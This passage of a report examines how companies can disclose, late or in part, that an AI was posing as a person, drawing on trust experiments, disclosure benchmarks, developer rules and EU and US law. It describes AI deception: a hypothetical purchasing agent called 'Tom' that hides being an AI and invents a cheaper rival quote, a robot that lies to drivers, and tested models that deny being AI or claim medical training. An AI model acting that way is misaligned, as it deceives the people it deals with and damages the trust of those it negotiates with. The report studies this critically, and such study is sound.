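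A company that discloses late also has to try to repair trust with words, just after showing that its words can be false. If Schweitzer and colleagues' result carries over, a promise to always label its agents from now on should reassure customers much less than it would if the company had only given bad service.

There are reasons to expect a better result than the experiment found. Its apology was for "taking so much" and did not mention or explain the lies, or offer any money back. A specific apology might have done more. The lies also persuaded more people to pass in the second round, so deceived participants probably lost money more often, which may account for some of their distrust. The long-run figure is an extrapolation from a seven-round game. Finally, every partner who lied also treated people unfairly at the start, so the experiment cannot show how much lying alone damages trust,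 whereas Anna may have given a correct and useful answer under a false name.

People also differ in how they react to a revealed lie. In negotiation research, people who believed that negotiators' abilities can change lowered their opinion of a counterpart's integrity after learning of a deception, while people who believed these abilities are fixed kept their first impressions. A company that looks only at the average reaction could therefore miss that some customers hardly react and others never return.

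When the experiment ended, participants learned that their partner did not exist. The researchers gave everyone an extra $5 to make up for any disappointment at not having played with a real one, but did not ask whether participants then trusted them less.

### A robot that said sorry

A robot's vague apology seems to work better than the scripted partner's did. In *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), people drove a friend to hospital in a simulation. A robot assistant falsely warned them of police on the road and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, the robot did one of five things: said only that it was sorry, apologized for deceiving them, apologized for deceiving them in more emotional language, apologized and explained that it had lied to stop them driving recklessly, or neither apologized nor admitted anything.

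None of the five responses fully restored trust. The bare "I'm sorry" did best, even though it did not admit the lie. Among the responses that did admit it, the one with an explanation did best.

The explanation's success is some comfort to the optimists, but the bare apology's success is more worrying. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people tend to attribute a robot's false statement to a malfunction. If an apology doesn't correct that impression, people mistake a failure of honesty for a failure of ability, which they forgive more easily. The partner in Schweitzer's study could not benefit in this way, because nobody would mistake two broken promises for a technical fault.

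The trust that the bare apology preserves rests on a false belief, as H does in the three-group comparison, so it doesn't count as repair. Anna's company could get a similar benefit by writing "Sorry for the confusion about Anna" and letting customers assume that the name had appeared by accident. In a survey, customers would report more trust after this message than after an honest one, at least until somebody found out that the company had picked the name deliberately.

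### What a disclosure can leave out

A vague apology is one form of partial disclosure, which is true but omits something that matters. An operator that has concealed an AI can leave out at least four different things:

- **The AI's nature.** The company admits that a reply was wrong but not that an AI wrote it. The customer may blame a person who does not exist.
- **The operator.** People learn that an account was a bot but not who ran it, so they have nobody to question or hold responsible. The researchers on r/changemyview named their accounts but not themselves.
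- **The purpose.** The customer learns that Anna is an AI but not that the company had told her to steer people towards the premium plan.
- **Past false statements.** The company admits that Anna is an AI and why it used her, but does not say that her phone bill was an invention.

A disclosure that leaves out the fact that it was an AI continues the original concealment. The other three omissions can remain even when a disclosure sounds complete. The evidence on them is uneven, and none of the experiments described here varied whether people learned who the operator was.

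The advice from the AI that hid its motive still had some influence after the debriefing. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) followed people for longer, with 22 adults chatting for a month with a companion called Day. They knew that Day was an AI, but not that it had a strategy and a goal for each conversation. In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed them, in stages, the profile Day had built of them, its instructions and what it had been trying to do.

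The reveal made some participants feel more in control and left others disenchanted. Learning an AI's purpose late can damage a user's relationship with it even when it never posed as a person. Yun and colleagues recommend letting users ask for such information when they want it. Their study cannot show whether revealing it in stages is gentler than revealing it all at once, because every participant received the staged version. Outside a laboratory, people could also see staged disclosure as a company admitting only what it has to.

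For false statements, the best evidence is still the study with the theft video, where pointing out one falsehood barely changed people's belief in the other. Leaving a falsehood out of a disclosure may do little damage to trust, because people don't know that anything is missing, but they go on believing the falsehood.

### Why people confess to part of it

People who cheat are also tempted to disclose only part of what they did. In *I cheated, but only a little*, Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014) found that people often confessed to only some of their cheating, especially those who had cheated as much as they could. They correctly expected a partial confession to be more believable than none, but it made them feel worse than confessing fully or not at all.

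A company has an incentive to make a partial admission, because one that customers believe can end their questions with little harm to the company. Nobody there need feel guilty about a message that a legal team wrote. The admission is also more misleading because it is believable. "Anna is an AI" is embarrassing for the company to say, so customers may reasonably assume that it has now told them the worst.

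Partial disclosure carries the risk that someone discovers the rest. In the invented ratings from earlier, full late disclosure leaves trust at 4.1. Suppose partial disclosure leaves it at 4.4 if nobody discovers the rest, and at 3.3 if someone does. Compared with full disclosure, the company gains 0.3 points in the first case and loses 0.8 in the second, so partial disclosure does better on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 27 per cent. With the earlier figures, complete silence did better than confessing up to a 70 per cent chance of discovery. The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but the threshold will generally be lower for partial disclosure than for silence, because partial disclosure preserves less trust when nobody discovers the rest.

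The figure of 3.3 depends on the assumption that customers deceived twice are less trusting than those deceived once. That is plausible, but Schweitzer's experiment did not test it, because the partner lied twice and no comparison group heard only one lie.

### When people were involved as well

Sometimes the statement "you were talking to an AI" is incomplete. Many services combine a chatbot with employees who take over in the same chat window when it gets stuck. In a field experiment and an online experiment, customers who learned before or during the chat that people were involved began to write more as they would to a person and cared more about the impression they were making. As a result, the chatbot could handle fewer requests by itself, and employees had more work.

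These experiments concerned how customers write, not how far they trust the company, but they suggest that customers care about hidden people as well as hidden machines. Someone might tell a chatbot about a debt, believing that no human is reading, then learn that an employee approved every reply. The label "AI assistant" would have caused that person's complaint about privacy. If Anna was an AI for the first ten messages and a person named Ruth for the last three, a full disclosure would have to say so.

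### From least to most damaging

The evidence supports a rough ranking of late, partial and forced disclosure by both the trust lost and the false beliefs people keep. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this ranking than for others.

| Rank, from least damaging | Form of disclosure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full disclosure before the conversation | Fairly good that it beats secrecy and exposure, though it can cost many sales |
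| 2 | Full and voluntary disclosure soon afterwards, while people can still change their decision | Weak, and mostly from laboratory debriefings |
| 3 | Full and voluntary disclosure only after a sale or other commitment | Weak, because the sales experiment measured purchases and not later trust |
| 4 | Partial disclosure, if the rest never comes out | Good that unnamed falsehoods survive, but weak on trust |
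| 5 | Exposure by someone else, followed by an admission | Moderate for people who hide their use of AI, but untested for AIs that posed as people |
| 6 | Partial disclosure, followed by exposure of the rest | Weak, and inferred mainly from the lasting effect of lies in trust games |

Partial disclosure is the hardest to rank. It might come second if only reported trust counted, since the robot's bare apology did better than any honest one. It ranks fourth because that trust depends on people not knowing something they would care about.

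The table has no separate row for disclosure in the middle of a conversation. The pizza experiment suggests that such disclosure can lower trust sharply, but it also lets people leave before they buy anything or say anything more. Someone who is about to tell an AI about their marriage may resent the interruption but still benefit from it.

The evidence is strongest for the gap between the first rank and the fifth. An operator that has already concealed its AI can no longer choose the first, so it needs to know how much the second differs from the fifth. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that being caught reduces trust, but no experiment described here, including theirs, compared an AI's voluntary late confession with its exposure.

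## What follows for AI agents that disclose late or in part

Operators have to act without that comparison. An AI agent that writes, phones, negotiates or posts for someone can interact with hundreds of people in a week, and any of them may ask whether it is a person.

### Two weeks as "Tom"

Suppose a small furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy timber. The agent signs its emails "Tom, Purchasing" and has been negotiating for two weeks with Ines, who runs sales at a sawmill. It has falsely told her that it liked the mill's stand at a trade fair and that another mill has quoted 5 per cent less. Ines has agreed to match the quote, which takes €2,000 off a €40,000 order, and the contract is nearly ready. Then she writes, "Odd question, but are you a real person?"

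The agent could say at once that it is an AI acting for the furniture maker, and pass the conversation to someone there. Ines would probably be annoyed and might withdraw the discount. But she hasn't signed anything, so she can still insist on dealing with a person, ask to see the rival quote or walk away. This ranks close to second among the forms of disclosure, though answering a direct question is less voluntary than admitting it unprompted.

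Alternatively, the agent could reply, "We use AI tools to help with our correspondence." This is true, but Ines would probably picture Tom tidying up his emails with a writing program. The sentence would be a fair description if a person had read and sent every email, but here it works only because she will misunderstand it. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true. If Ines later learns the rest, she will also remember that she asked directly. The furniture maker might excuse the name "Tom" as thoughtless, but it could hardly say that about a carefully worded answer.

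Ines has asked whether she is talking to an AI, so the agent can delay telling her only by lying, changing the subject or ignoring her, and the company would later have to admit that too. The loan experiment suggests that waiting until she has signed would protect the deal, but most of the borrowers in it suspected nothing, so the result may not apply to her.

Suppose an immediate admission costs the company the €2,000 discount but keeps the mill as a supplier, and replacing the mill later would cost €10,000. Waiting is then financially better for the company if the chance that Ines finds out and leaves is below 20 per cent. She is already suspicious, so the chance may well be higher. The calculation also leaves out the harm to her mill, which would give up €2,000 because of a quote that doesn't exist.

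Some human buyers invent rival quotes too, so admitting that Tom is an AI corrects only one of the things Ines has been misled about.

### What a late disclosure should contain

The agent can answer Ines's question immediately, but a person with authority over the order should follow up with a full account. The owner could write:

> Tom is an AI agent that we use to buy timber. Nobody here wrote or checked the emails you received. We told it to get the lowest price it could. It did not see your stand at the fair, and no other mill quoted us 5 per cent less. You agreed to the discount because of that false claim about a lower quote, so please reconsider the discount. We won't hold you to the price, and you can drop the order at no cost. I'm sorry. My direct number is below.

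Some parts of this email have better evidence behind them than others.

| Element | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The AI's nature | Partly experiments. People trusted companies that were open about their chatbots more than secretive ones, but they were judging written descriptions. |
| Its operator | Inference. No experiment described here tested this. |
| Its aim | Partly experiments. People thought less of an adviser's advice after learning its hidden motive, though their plans changed less. |
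| Which statements were false | Experiments. Pointing out one false detail greatly reduced belief in it, while an unnamed one survived. |
| Which decisions to reconsider | Mostly inference, from experiments in which people lost trust in an AI but kept the opinions it had encouraged. |
| A way to undo those decisions | Inference, from the argument about lost choice and the APA rule that lets deceived participants withdraw their data. |

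Telling Ines which decision to reconsider may still help, even though she knows why she gave the discount. As with Anna's premium plan, people can distrust an adviser and still keep the decision it encouraged. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A warning about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot, but it didn't make people much less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to make amends. The warning appeared during the conversation and named no particular piece of advice, so a specific message afterwards might do better.

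Unlike a person who has lied for two weeks, the furniture maker has every email, so it can list Tom's factual claims and check each one. If nobody can establish whether a claim was true, the owner should say so. A phone agent leaves such a record only if someone keeps recordings or transcripts.

Public posts are harder to correct, because the operator doesn't know who read them. An announcement elsewhere will miss many readers, as Cursor's post on Reddit presumably did. A correction attached to each post would reach people who return to that post, and the operator could also write to everyone who replied.

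### Whether models admit to being AI

Ines will get an honest answer only if the model behind Tom gives one. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, tested this by asking models 20 versions of the question. They sorted the replies into three kinds:

- explicit disclosure, such as "I'm an AI";
- an ambiguous response, which avoids the question;
- non-disclosure, in which the model claims to be human or denies being an AI.

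Only the first counted as disclosure. "We use AI tools" would presumably be an ambiguous response, since it doesn't say what Tom is.

When prompted as ordinary "helpful assistants", most of the six text models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. Giving them a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, lowered the disclosure rate below 50 per cent for most of them. Adding an instruction not to say they were AI lowered it below 1.5 per cent for all six. With that instruction in place, disclosure stayed below 25 per cent even when the prompt began with "Always disclose you are AI when asked".

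Tom's instructions probably fall between these cases, with a name and a job but nothing about whether to admit being an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a closer situation by giving models roles such as a bank's customer service agent and asking them questions that real people had written or spoken in five languages. When asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AIs between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the six speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 86 per cent and its older GPT-4o only 13 per cent.

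The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did, so Ines might get a different answer to "are you a real person?" than to "are you an AI?". Conversation length had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model could disclose more often, less often or about as often as before, depending on the subject. A company that tests its agent with one question at the start of a chat therefore learns little about what the agent will say after two weeks of emails.

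Many people don't ask as plainly as Ines did. *RealityTest* asked 784 people what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI, and only 31 per cent of the replies were direct questions. In other replies, people asked about their conversation partner's life, set a task or didn't raise the matter. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real person. A supplier may be just as reluctant to risk offending a good customer by asking.

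In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open-weight models questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge, without asking directly whether they were AI. Without a professional persona, the models acknowledged being AI in more than 99 per cent of their answers. When they played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a musician or a small business owner, the average fell to 36 per cent. Some models playing a neurosurgeon said they had gone to medical school and done a surgical residency.

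Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the neurosurgeons' disclosure rate from 23 to 67 per cent, whereas "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26. The furniture maker could easily add the first sentence to Tom's instructions, but it would have to test the result, since a third of the neurosurgeons' answers still did not disclose. The sentence would also probably fail if another instruction told Tom to conceal being an AI, as the disclosure rule did in the tests by Gausen and colleagues.

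Developers have since released newer models, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. The more durable finding is that the same model can be open or evasive depending on its operator's instructions.

### What developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets a company give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude is not supposed to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest with people it does not work for, including the other side in a negotiation, which would cover Ines. Deliberately creating a false impression with true statements counts as deception, so the answer about "AI tools" would break the rules too.

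A published rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 admitted being an AI nearly 90 per cent of the time when it had no role to play. Adding one sentence that instructed it never to do so reduced the rate to less than 5 per cent. Some of the test scenarios involved AI companions, where a model might treat being asked whether it is an AI as part of a game, but that excuse would not apply in customer service.

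Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should follow the instructions of the company that builds a product on it unless OpenAI's higher-ranking rules forbid this. OpenAI gives these companies "broad latitude" because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That reasoning works badly for concealment, because people who don't know they are dealing with an AI have no reason to go elsewhere.

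Ines is not a user in the usual sense. Tom treats her emails as outside material, which has no authority under the Spec to give the model instructions. This rule keeps a stranger from taking over the agent by email, but it does not permit the agent to lie to Ines. The furniture maker can tell Tom what to do and Ines can't, so she depends on rules that neither of them wrote. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It revised the Spec in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

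Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI, or to add a filter that catches questions about identity. A phone call has no screen to show an AI label, and a dishonest operator can leave the label off. In both cases, a model that always answered truthfully would protect people who asked.

### When the law requires disclosure

In the European Union, Tom's answer comes two weeks too late. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not change the substance of these transparency duties.

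The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty to inform people had no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Authorities consider intent and cooperation when they set a fine, so a prompt confession might reduce it. The confession would still miss the legal deadline, and Um also considers telling people afterwards to be too late.

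Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, an agent that handles correspondence or negotiates must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for. An email could carry an AI label at the top, but a vague word like "assistant" or a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI" is not enough. The agent must also disclose when someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it. The answer about "AI tools" therefore fails both because it is vague and because it avoids a direct question. Replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent are exempt.

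These guidelines interpret the Act but are not law. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after being formally adopted in all language versions. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a page last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

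The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. If the furniture maker bought a ready-made agent and only named it "Tom", the provider should already have built the agent to identify itself. The Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, so researchers can still run experiments in which people don't know they are talking to an AI, subject to the usual ethical rules.

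US states have chosen different moments:

- **At the start and at intervals.** Under a New York law in force since November 2025, AI companions must identify themselves at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation.
- **At intervals for minors.** California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.
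- **On request.** Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose it when someone clearly asks. Licensed professions must disclose at the start of high-risk dealings.
- **No fixed moment.** California's bot law of 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale or influence their vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

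Requiring agents to disclose that they are AIs when asked helps people like Ines, who suspect something and say so, although Utah's rule is aimed at consumers, not companies negotiating over timber. Such a rule does little for the majority, who never ask directly. Reminders suit AI companions, because someone who knew at the start that they were talking to an AI can lose sight of it after months of affectionate messages. For most other agents, only disclosure at the start protects people before they have told the agent anything or agreed to a price.

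### What early disclosure would cost

People who design agents can object that early disclosure also reduces effects that are good for the person deceived. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, for example, the AI weakened belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory nearly twice as much when people thought it was human.

That drawback is not inevitable, since Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference. The benefit might also shrink if health services relied on it, because people who learned that some "trainee social workers" were AIs could begin to doubt the real ones, as Kelman worried. An opening notice that the partner may be a person or an AI might keep some of the benefit, but none of these experiments tested one.

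For role-play and companionship, Gausen and colleagues propose that the AI be required to disclose only when someone asks directly. A user who enjoys the illusion can keep it and still check whenever they like. They considered but rejected a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always force an honest answer, because people would have to know the phrase and a scammer could train a model to ignore it.

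This answer is good for someone who chose an AI companion but poor for someone approached by an agent using a human name, because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who suspect nothing won't ask. The effect protected by concealment also often benefits mainly the operator. Tom's human name may have made Ines friendlier, for example, but the furniture maker received the €2,000.

Some benefits will still be lost. Under Um's argument, concealment is permissible for a sufficiently important purpose, and correcting a dangerous medical belief is more likely to qualify than getting a discount on oak. Even then, the operator would have to show that an openly labelled AI could not do nearly as well.

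### Trust that the agent has not earned

A well-written email from the owner to Ines may restore more trust than the company deserves. When a person apologizes in detail, the effort is some evidence that they have thought about what they did. An AI can produce an equally detailed apology in seconds, whether or not anything has changed. The furniture maker could have the agent write 50 versions and send the one that test readers found most reassuring. That version might well be vague, since the robot's bare "I'm sorry" did better than any apology that admitted the lie.

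Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for "appropriate reliance", meaning that people rely on an agent when reliance is warranted and check or overrule it when it isn't. They warn that an agent can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy without being competent. They would judge success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene at the right times, not just by whether people approve of the agent.

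By this standard, even U, the trust of people who knew about the AI from the start, can be too high. Suppose 60 per cent of an agent's claims are true. People who knew from the start that it was an AI believe 80 per cent of its claims, and people who learned this late believe 65 per cent. An apology that raised the second figure to 80 per cent would close the gap caused by the concealment, but the people who learned late would then believe more false claims. When L reaches U, the deception penalty has gone, but both groups may still trust the agent too much or too little.

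To test whether an apology helps people judge the company running an AI agent, researchers could send the same apology from companies that have changed their practices and companies that haven't. Recipients would then decide whether to accept the company's next claim or spend a little money checking it. If the apology made them trust both kinds of company equally, it would have restored trust without giving them any reason for it.

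Ines can run a small version of this test herself. She can take up the offer to reopen the price, which could cost the furniture maker money, and she can easily check whether the agent's next email carries a label. The owner's regret is harder to verify, so if the agent mentions another rival quote, she should ask to see it.
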